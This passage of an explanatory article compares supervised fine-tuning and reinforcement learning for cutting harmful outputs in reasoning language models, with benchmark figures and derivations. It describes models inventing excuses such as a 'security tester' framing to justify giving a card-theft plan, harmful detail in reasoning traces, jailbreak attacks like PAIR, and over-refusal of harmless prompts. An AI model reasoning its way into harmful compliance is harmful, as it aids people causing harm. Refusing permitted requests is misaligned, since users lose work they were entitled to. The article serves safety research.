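# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for reducing harmful outputs in reasoning language models

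## Why reasoning models give harmful answers, and the two ways to train them not to

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's o-series. Users can see the trace in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but companies that sell online access to their models usually hide it. Writing a trace makes models better at mathematics, programming and science. It does not reliably make them better at refusing harmful requests, and it makes many models worse at it.

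Developers have two main ways to correct this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to make it more likely to produce given example responses, which here show safe reasoning followed by a safe answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use these techniques to teach reasoning in the first place. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to turn a chat model into a reasoning model: SFT on reasoning traces, RL with rewards for good reasoning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. All three aim to improve accuracy, while the choice between SFT and RL discussed here concerns separate training for safety.

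### What counts as a harmful response

Research comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning mostly defines a harmful output as one in which the model complies with a harmful request, a definition Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) state explicitly in *Beyond SFT*. This is narrower than "harmful" could be, since the word could also cover insults, stereotypes, leaked personal data or bad medical advice. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful response, according to a judge, which is usually another language model with written criteria. Many papers call this the "attack success rate", even when the prompts are plain questions rather than attacks.

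A model that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) treat the two rates as a trade-off and call for both to be low.

The harmful-response rate also depends on which text the judge reads. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the final answer, and let $h(x,\cdot)=1$ when the judge finds substantive help with the harmful request $x$ in a piece of text. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use three versions:

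- $h(x,a)$, which covers the answer only;
- $\max\{h(x,z),\,h(x,a)\}$, which counts harm in either part;
- $h(x,\,z+a)$, a single verdict on the complete output.

A response that reasons through several poisons and then declines to answer is safe on the answer-only measure and harmful on the either-part measure. Small reasoning models also sometimes reach their length limit before giving an answer, which makes their harmful-response rate depend on how missing answers are counted. VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, answered only 63.8% of one set of prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were harmful. Counting every missing answer as safe lowers the rate to 11.7%, but this makes the model look safer than it is because it treats unfinished responses as refusals.

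Six public benchmarks matter most for what follows. Some of them include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

| Benchmark | Contents | What it counts | Good direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, alone or inside jailbreaks | Share of requests the model carries out | Lower |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | How harmful each answer is, often converted to a share of harmful answers | Lower |
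| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests, many in disguise, and harmless ones that resemble them | Share of harmful requests answered; share of harmless ones refused | Lower on both |
| AttaQ | Adversarial questions in seven categories of harm, such as deception and violence | Average safety score from 0 to 1 | Higher |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, drawn from government regulations and company policies | Share of prompts the model refuses or handles safely | Higher |
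| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones | Share of harmless prompts the model answers in full | Higher (lower where a paper reports refusals) |

Jia and colleagues score AttaQ differently from the other benchmarks. They use a reward model, a network that grades the quality of a response, so a score of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of the answers were safe.

### How large the gap is

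Jia and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. In AttaQ's deception category, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the chat model 0.91, where higher is better. For harmful information, they scored 0.37 and 0.90. Explicit content was one of the reasoning model's better categories, but it still scored 0.52 against the chat model's 0.89.

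This comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek made its model by teacher distillation, which means fine-tuning on responses written by a stronger model, in this case R1. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, not from the Instruct model in the comparison. So part of the gap comes from safety training that the reasoning model never had, rather than safety training it lost.

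A better-matched pair shows a smaller gap. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.3, a chat model with its own safety training, with a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into it. On AIR-Bench, Llama was safe 52.9% of the time and the distilled model 46.0%. The drop was much larger on a test of whether a model will run malicious code, where Llama was safe 70.4% of the time and the distilled model 43.2%. R1 itself was safer than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on AIR-Bench (51.6% against 38.8%) but less safe on malicious code (49.6% against 82.2%). The safest model in the study was a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 70.1% on AIR-Bench and 95.4% on malicious code. A reasoning model can therefore be comparatively safe, and how safe it is seems to depend on how much safety work the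 developer has done.

Later measurements fit that reading. Kini and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had a safety score of 80% on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, while distilled reasoning models scored 20%. Latif and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model with "Instruct" and "Think" versions developed from the same base. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of requests, the finished Instruct version to 3.9% and the finished Think version to 7.6%. The Instruct and Think versions had different training data and objectives, though, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between them.

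When the same researchers tested a wider set of models, reasoning models did not always give harmful answers more often than ordinary chat models. Three commercial models gave harmful answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests on two benchmarks, while two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters did so for more than half. But VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, had lower rates than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, even when its missing answers were left out of the count.

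The rate also doesn't measure how bad a harmful answer is. Zhou and colleagues took questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and used two reward models to grade the answers for helpfulness. The reasoning models' answers got higher grades. They were more detailed and better organised, which makes a harmful answer worse.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison. Their users choose a mode: with thinking on, the model writes a trace and then an answer, and with thinking off it writes the answer straight away. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, put this formally as one set of parameters $\theta$ with a switch $m$:

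$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m), \qquad y = \begin{cases}(z,a) & m = \text{on}\\ a & m = \text{off.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over responses $y$. The modes use the same model, so any difference in safety between them cannot come from different training data or a different starting model.

In AttaQ's deception category, Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when they turned thinking on. Latif and colleagues made the same comparison on four sizes of Qwen3, using different prompts and counting harm only in the final answer. With thinking on, the harmful-response rate rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the next smallest, from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the last rise was just short of statistical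 significance. When harm in the reasoning trace also counted, the rate rose clearly at every size, by 5.2 to 13.4 points.

Newer models that accept images show a wider gap. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 (in two sizes) and Gemma 4 harmful requests that combined an image with text. On the harder half of their test, thinking raised the harmful-response rate by 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points. Between a quarter and a third of the requests got a safe answer in one mode and an unsafe answer in the other. In those cases, the unsafe answer came from the thinking mode about four to six times as often as from the non-thinking mode. A user who wants a harmful answer can therefore choose the less safe mode.

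Ri and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests. They sampled 32 responses per prompt with and without thinking, and compared whether the majority complied or refused. Thinking didn't change the majority result for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model. On the remaining prompts, it made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. These results suggest that thinking mostly makes a model more or less willing to comply with requests of either kind. In a study that tests only harmful prompts, greater willingness will look like a loss of safety and less willingness will look like a gain.

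### Harm in the trace

A reasoning model's output includes its reasoning trace as well as its answer. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same safety criteria to R1's traces and answers, the traces were less safe on all four benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, 48.5% of traces and 51.6% of answers were safe. On a set of jailbreaks, the figures were 18.9% and 33.2%. In the more serious of the two patterns they describe, the trace sets out usable methods before reaching a refusal. In the other, the trace identifies the problem early and turns to harmless ways to help, but still includes some general information.

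*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of reasoning traces and final answers in fifteen models, including Gemini-Pro-3.1, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, using about 41,000 prompts per model. Two judge models graded every trace and answer against twenty safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). Traces had a higher average severity than answers in all fifteen models, but the differences were tiny. The largest, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was 1.047 against 1.019. When only grades of 4 or more count as unsafe, an unsafe trace came before a safe answer in 3.05% of cases for the worst model, DeepMath-Zero-7B, and in less than 0.5% for each commercial model. Several models more often produced a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer.

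So the finding from R1 also holds for newer models, though the amount of harm varies a great deal. The finding matters for training because the simplest reward in RL, an outcome reward, is based only on the final answer, so the contents of the trace don't affect the score.

### Where the harmful answers come from

This effect can occur without training on harmful material. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. On StrongREJECT, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% after it. (The threshold for harm was strict, at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.) The rate rose in models trained with SFT alone, with RL alone and with both. One of them, s1.1, was trained on only a thousand reasoning examples.

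Many of the traces contain an excuse for answering. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this, and then supplied the plan. Other traces assumed that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story or research. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounts for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models could still classify the requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly labelled the request as harmful or illegal, and when asked directly whether a StrongREJECT prompt was safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

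To see what had changed inside the model, the two researchers looked for a "compliance direction", a pattern in the network's internal activations that separates complying responses from refusing ones. At the last token of a harmful prompt, s1.1-7B's activations were strongly on the complying side, while those of the chat model it came from were strongly on the refusing side. A second direction tracked the model's representation of how harmful the request was. Its value dropped after the excuses in the trace, and refusals returned when the researchers raised it again.

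That first measurement is taken before the trace begins, and it agrees with a result from Ri and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, and it predicted fairly well whether the response would end in a refusal (an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they cut traces off a fifth of the way through and sampled several endings for each, the endings nearly always agreed. Most of the apparent wavering later in the trace, between "this is wrong" and "but perhaps", had no measurable effect on the outcome.

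*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports, based on probes, that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong internal signal for refusal throughout the trace and lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. It attributes the loss to a small number of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. This is hard to reconcile with an outcome that is mostly fixed at the start, though the accounts may be true of different models. The disagreement matters for training because both SFT and RL can change the content of a trace. If the outcome depends on the trace, better traces should give safer answers. If the prompt has already determined the outcome, training could produce more careful-sounding traces without changing the decision.

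### The two objectives

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two methods side by side. SFT starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$, each with a finished response $y$, and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the responses in the dataset. For safety training of a reasoning model, each response $y$ normally contains both a reasoning trace and an answer.

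RL needs the prompts but no responses. It solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward. In words: adjust the parameters until the model's own responses earn the highest possible score on average. Trainers usually subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over responses lies from another, here the model in training from the model $\pi_0$ at the start, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. Without such a penalty the model can drift a long way from its starting point in pursuit of reward.

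The two are closer than they look. A gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters, and for a single response it is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \text{ in SFT,} \qquad r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \text{ in RL.}$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both make a piece of text more probable. SFT takes the text from a dataset and always gives it full weight, while RL uses text the model generates and weights it by the reward.

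One can write SFT as a special case of RL with the reward $\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the example response. Only an exact copy of the example earns a reward, and that reward is larger the less likely the model is to produce the copy. An example far from the model's usual way of writing therefore carries a very large implicit reward. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to remove this imbalance.

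### One harmful prompt, one training step

Take the request for a plan to steal card details, and suppose that the model usually answers it with the security-tester excuse.

In an SFT step, the dataset already contains a response to this prompt, with a trace explaining that the plan would help someone commit theft and an answer that declines and perhaps offers advice on protecting card data. The training program feeds the prompt and response to the model together, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If it gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.02, the loss there is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$; a word it gives 0.9 adds only about 0.1. The program then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the example more likely, with the largest effect where the model would have written something else. The model generates nothing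 during this step, so its own excuse never appears and becomes less likely only because the example becomes more likely.

In an RL step, the model first samples several responses to a prompt, called rollouts. In a group of four, for example, two might use the excuse and provide the plan, one might refuse cleanly, and one might list some methods of theft in its trace before refusing. A judge reads only the final answers and gives the two harmful responses 0 and the two refusals 1. Many safety studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The average here is 0.5, so GRPO makes the refusals more likely and the harmful responses less likely. It applies each rollout's relative score to every token in that rollout. Because the judge never read the trace, the list of theft methods is reinforced as much as the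 clean refusal.

If all four rollouts had complied, each reward would have equaled the average, and the step would have taught the model nothing about this prompt, however harmful the responses were. Wang and colleagues and Latif and colleagues designed their training methods partly to avoid this problem. SFT does not have it, because it trains on a supplied example whether or not the model could have written it.

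SFT and RL differ in who writes the text the model trains on. An SFT example may come from a person, a stronger model, or the model itself at an earlier point. When it comes from another source, the model practises on sentences it would not have produced, but in use it has to continue from its own. Jiang and colleagues point out that imitation learning in general suffers from this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets later, and that small errors can compound as the response goes on. RL is on-policy, which means that the model trains on responses it currently produces. RL therefore corrects mistakes the model really makes, but it can only strengthen behaviour that appears at least occasionally in those responses.

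The two methods also give the model different feedback. SFT provides a target for every token but no information about what was wrong with the model's own attempt. RL gives a single score to a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long. The score doesn't show which sentences were responsible for it, but it can discourage a response as well as reinforce it.

For SFT, the developer has to provide finished safe responses, including their reasoning traces, and the model will copy any faults in them. RL requires prompts, a scorer that can tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and enough computing power to generate and grade many responses at every step. Both methods need some harmless prompts, because if every prompt is harmful, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to refuse everything.

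Preference methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) fall between SFT and RL. They take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The pairs usually exist before training starts, as in SFT, but the model learns from bad responses as well as good ones, as in RL.

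## How to fine-tune on safe example answers

Supervised fine-tuning for safety takes five steps: collect prompts, get a reasoning trace and an answer for each, discard the unsafe responses, train on the rest, and test the model. About a thousand examples are often enough. Published methods differ mainly in who writes the examples and what the reasoning traces contain.

### The procedure from prompts to testing

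Developers usually take harmful prompts from public collections, which overlap heavily. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. Some developers add jailbreaks so that the model also trains on disguised requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, combined each of 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates.

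The training set also needs harmless prompts, though not many. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. When they left out the harmless prompts, the model refused up to 54.7% of harmless test prompts. Including them reduced this to 12% or less, but the harmful-response rate rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. The harmless training and test prompts both came from XSTest, so the model may refuse other kinds of harmless prompts more often.

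Once each prompt has a response, a safety judge checks the response. The judge is often a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. The best judge, Meta's guard model Llama-Guard, agreed with the human label 88.2% of the time, while a program that searched for stock refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time. Even the best judge was therefore wrong on about 12% of responses, and some of a judge's mistakes end up in the training data.

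The model then trains on the responses that pass. When the reasoning trace is much longer than the answer, most of the text the model learns from is reasoning. The training run can be very short. The STAR-1 team made five passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 40 updates of the model's parameters. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also matters. Zhang and colleagues got the best balance between safety and reasoning at $5\times10^{-6}$. A rate of $10^{-6}$ left many more harmful answers, and rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ damaged both safety and reasoning.

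Many developers save memory with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

Testing needs harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and ordinary reasoning problems, none of them from the training set. It also helps to score the tests with a different judge from the one that filtered the data. If the same guard model does both and wrongly labels some kind of harmful response as safe, it will let those responses into the training set and miss them again in the test.

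### Copying a stronger model

Examples most often come from teacher distillation. SafeChain, the first safety dataset with long reasoning traces, contains 40,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 generated in its usual style, without special instructions about safety. SafeChain sampled five responses to each prompt, kept the prompt only if Llama-Guard classified all five as safe, and picked one of the five at random.

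Training on SafeChain has had weak and sometimes harmful effects. When Jia and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on it, the model's average AttaQ score, where higher is safer, stayed at 0.37. Qwen3-8B, which started out much safer, fell from 0.73 to 0.49. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found that SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe. Its harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 4.5% to 39.0%, even though a guard model had approved the training responses.

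The STAR-1 dataset is forty times smaller, and its makers gave R1 far more guidance. They wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for responding. GPT-4o assigned each of the 40,961 prompts to one or more categories. R1 then received each prompt with the matching policy and reasoned about how the rules applied. This approach comes from deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its own reasoning models. Each finished example includes the prompt, trace and answer but not the policy, so the fine-tuned model has to learn to recall the rules.

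GPT-4o then scored every example on three criteria:

- whether the trace and answer were safe, honest and helpful;
- whether the trace used only the relevant rules;
- whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer.

Only 2,368 examples, fewer than 6%, got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the most common sources and categories. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on this set raised its average share of safe responses on four safety benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3%.

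Other groups have had mixed results with the same data and model. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that STAR-1 cut the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 73.5% to 9.0%, but Lee and colleagues measured a fall from 63.6% to only 47.9%. Much of the difference is probably due to training method, since Lee and colleagues used LoRA throughout, whereas the STAR-1 team updated all of the model's parameters. Even with LoRA, though, STAR-1 cut the rate from 54.0% to 3.5% on the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, which is based on Llama. Comparisons that use STAR-1 as a baseline may therefore understate its effect on some models.

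SafeKey trains on STAR-1's examples but adds a component, called a safety head, to strengthen the signals inside the network that separate safe from unsafe requests. In Lee and colleagues' tests on StrongREJECT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 33.9% of requests with SafeKey, compared with 47.9% with STAR-1 alone. Qwen3-1.7B gave more harmful answers with SafeKey (18.2%) than with STAR-1 alone (7.7%).

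### Five faults in copied reasoning

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason that safe answers from R1 teach so little. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on R1 responses that ReasoningShield, a judge built for reasoning traces, had approved. On plain harmful questions the harmful-response rate fell from 60% to 20%. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%. When they read the training traces, they found five risky patterns:

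- **Missing safety awareness:** the trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation:** the trace debates whether to carry out the harmful request itself.
- **Weak vacillation:** the trace rejects the harmful request but debates whether to go along with its innocent-looking framing, such as a character that the user wants the model to play.
- **Harmful additions:** the trace supplies details that would help someone do harm, such as the ingredients of a poison.
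- **Inconsistency:** the answer contradicts the trace, for instance by complying after the trace has settled on refusal.

ReasoningShield removed many examples of the other patterns but not weak vacillation, whose share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. It probably missed these examples because a trace that goes back and forth about playing a character contains nothing harmful for a judge to detect. The researchers tested the effect of weak vacillation with training sets of 250 examples each. Removing the four other patterns did not lower the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

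Only 6.6% of R1's responses were free of all five patterns, so filtering out the rest would discard most of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead changed R1's prompt, instructing it to assess the risks first, to refuse immediately if the request broke the rules, and not to consider other ways of fulfilling it, even in fiction. PAIR's average success rate across four models was 63% after training on R1's ordinary safe responses and 13% after training on the new ones.

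R1 generated both sets, so the difference cannot be due to the quality of the teacher model. A response that is safe to show a user can still be a poor training example.

### When the examples don't suit the model

Examples that work well for one model may also do little for another. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score by 0.39 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but by only 0.02 on Granite 4.0 Tiny, a small IBM model that combines the transformer and Mamba architectures. Granite's higher starting score left it less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the DeepSeek-derived model scored higher than Granite after training.

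Their explanation is that R1 wrote STAR-1, and the DeepSeek-derived model had already learned from R1's writing. To check this, they measured how probable the least predictable 60% of the tokens in the data were under each model. The tokens were more probable under the DeepSeek-derived model, which fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Results from Qwen3-1.7B suggest that training on unfamiliar data can still reduce harmful responses. Lee and colleagues measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each position. Its perplexity was 7.35 on STAR-1's examples and 1.55 on text it had written itself. Training on STAR-1 nevertheless cut its harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 36.1% to 7.7%, slightly below the 9.6% it reached after training on its own text. The stronger argument against unfamiliar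 examples is that training on another model's reasoning can degrade abilities the model already has, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

### Having the model write its own examples

A model can avoid this mismatch by writing its own examples, but a model that complies with harmful requests will mostly produce harmful ones. ThinkSafe, the method Lee and colleagues propose, gets around this with a temporary instruction:

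1. Put a sentence before each harmful prompt stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. Leave harmless prompts as they are.
2. Sample one response to each prompt from the model, including its reasoning trace.
3. Discard every response that Llama-Guard-3 classifies as unsafe.
4. Remove the added sentence and fine-tune the model on the original prompts with the remaining responses.

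The model wrote its refusals in response to the instruction. In the last step, it learns to produce them when it sees only the harmful prompt.

Lee and colleagues summarise safety with an average error, the mean of four percentages: the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refuses. ThinkSafe lowered this average from 19.6% to 4.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 22.6% to 5.1% on Qwen3-4B. It had the lowest average error of the SFT methods they compared on six of seven models. The exception was the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where STAR-1 had an average error of 13.6% and ThinkSafe 19.1%. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe also had a lower average error than GRPO.

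Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and scored the harmful-response tests, which could bias the results in the method's favour. The results barely changed when the researchers filtered with a different guard model, WildGuard. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to give harmful answers that Llama-Guard-3 misses, although Llama-Guard-3 still scored the tests.

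The instruction appears to be essential. Lee and colleagues also sampled Qwen3-8B without it, keeping a prompt only if all five responses were safe, as SafeChain does. The average error after training was 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, this rule keeps the prompt with probability $\alpha^5$. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept, compared with 77% for one it answers safely 95% of the time. The training set is therefore weighted toward prompts the model already handled well. However, ThinkSafe samples only one response per prompt, so part of its advantage may come from its more lenient rule rather than the instruction.

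On Qwen3-0.6B, simply telling the model to refuse also led to fewer harmful answers after training than asking it to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing. It made little difference whether the instruction to refuse came before or after the prompt.

### Why the model's own safe responses change it least

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for training on examples the model writes itself. Training moves the model towards the distribution the examples come from. If two sets of examples are equally safe, training on the set closer to the model's current behaviour should disturb its other abilities less.

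Take one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ before safety training. Let $S$ be the set of responses that the guard accepts, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability that the model writes one of them. Sampling from the model and keeping only accepted responses gives the distribution

$$p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\alpha}\quad\text{for } y \text{ in } S,\qquad p^+(y)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

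Now let $r$ be any other source of accepted responses, such as a teacher model whose unsafe responses have been filtered out. Its KL divergence from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\in S} r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Inside $S$, the definition of $p^+$ gives $p(y)=\alpha\,p^+(y)$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

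The first term is the distance added by ruling out unsafe responses, and it is the same for every $r$. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $r=p^+$. So the model's own filtered responses are the closest possible safe target.

Suppose a model complies with a request 60% of the time, gives refusal A 30% of the time and gives refusal B 10% of the time. Filtering out the compliant answers leaves 75% A and 25% B, and the distance from the original model is $-\ln 0.4\approx0.92$. A teacher that writes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time is just as safe, but its distance from the original model is about 1.87.

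ThinkSafe uses exactly this closest target for harmless prompts, but not for harmful ones, because the refusal instruction can change which refusals the model prefers as well as how often it refuses. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe's examples are still closer to the target on average than a teacher's if adding the instruction changes the model's preferences among safe responses less than switching to the teacher would. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this condition holds for any particular model. The low perplexity of ThinkSafe's data is indirect evidence that it often does.

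The method works only if the model can already recognise harm and refuse when told to. Yong and Bach found that many reasoning models recognise harm. The smallest ones are less reliable. The guard rejected 12.9% of the refusals that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote under instruction, compared with 0.2% for Qwen3-8B. Training lowered the smaller model's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT only from 82.1% to 74.1%. For a model with no earlier safety training, Lee and colleagues expect that developers may first need a teacher or RL.

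ThinkSafe's examples also go out of date during training, because the original model writes them all at the start. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the model write new responses throughout training.

### How much reasoning to include

Jiang and colleagues found in the SafeChain paper that R1 models gave safer answers when forced to skip their reasoning, so safe examples may need little or no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested traces of several lengths: those R1 wrote under their improved instructions, short traces from GPT-4o, template traces in which GPT-4o checked the request against eight categories of harm, and an empty trace followed by a stock refusal. The table gives the average attack success rate over plain questions and two kinds of jailbreak.

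| Training examples | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| R1's ordinary safe responses | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| R1 with improved instructions | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Template reasoning | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
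| No reasoning | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

Short reasoning and template reasoning worked about as well as R1's longer traces, though each test used only 50 harmful questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The longer traces had much the same structure as the short ones but also considered other readings of the request, such as that the user was merely curious. These extra readings rarely changed the verdict.

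Removing the reasoning completely was much less reliable. It did not help the 7-billion-parameter model but gave the lowest rate of all on Qwen3-14B. Lee and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they removed the traces from ThinkSafe's refusals and kept them for harmless prompts. The average error rose from 29.5% to 44.4% on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 33.7% on the 8-billion-parameter one, but fell slightly on Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6% to 27.0%. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt the model's habits of reasoning, but they did not test this directly. Their explanation would fit the drop in Qwen3-4B's average score on reasoning problems, from 77.2% to 57.8%.

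The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Zhang and colleagues shortened the reasoning, whereas Lee and colleagues deleted it. The results suggest that a reasoning trace should include some assessment of the request but can be short.

DirectRefusal, from *Safety Tax* (2025), uses even less text. It pairs every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence trace, stating that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. It makes models safer than SafeChain does but lowers their reasoning accuracy more. It also makes them refuse too many harmless prompts. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B refused 37.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after DirectRefusal and 6.8% after STAR-1. Both datasets consist of harmful prompts, but STAR-1's traces explain why each one is harmful, which may help the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

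SafePath trains the model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" and doesn't train it on the rest of the response. With the original 400 examples, it barely changed Qwen3-8B's harmful-response rate on HarmBench (35.1% before, 35.2% after). When Lee and colleagues trained it on the same prompts as ThinkSafe, the average error fell to 11.5%, still well above ThinkSafe's 4.5%.

### Changing the structure of the reasoning

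According to In and colleagues, the order of the steps in a trace matters more than its length. Reasoning models learn mostly from mathematics and code, where the model first restates the problem and then solves it. That routine has no step for checking whether the problem should be solved. The reasoning models they tested, like those Yong and Bach tested, recognised harmful requests and usually complied anyway. Prompting the models to consider the user's intent first was not enough to prevent this. One small model, asked for a sexist email about a colleague, reasoned that this would be harassment and then wrote the email because the user had requested it.

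Their method, AltTrain, which In and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, inserts a decision between the two steps. They built its 1,000 examples from 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which they drew at random from SafeChain. Each trace has three parts:

1. **Understanding the problem:** the first sentence of R1's own trace for that prompt.
2. **Assessing harm:** one sentence from GPT-4o stating whether the request is harmful and why.
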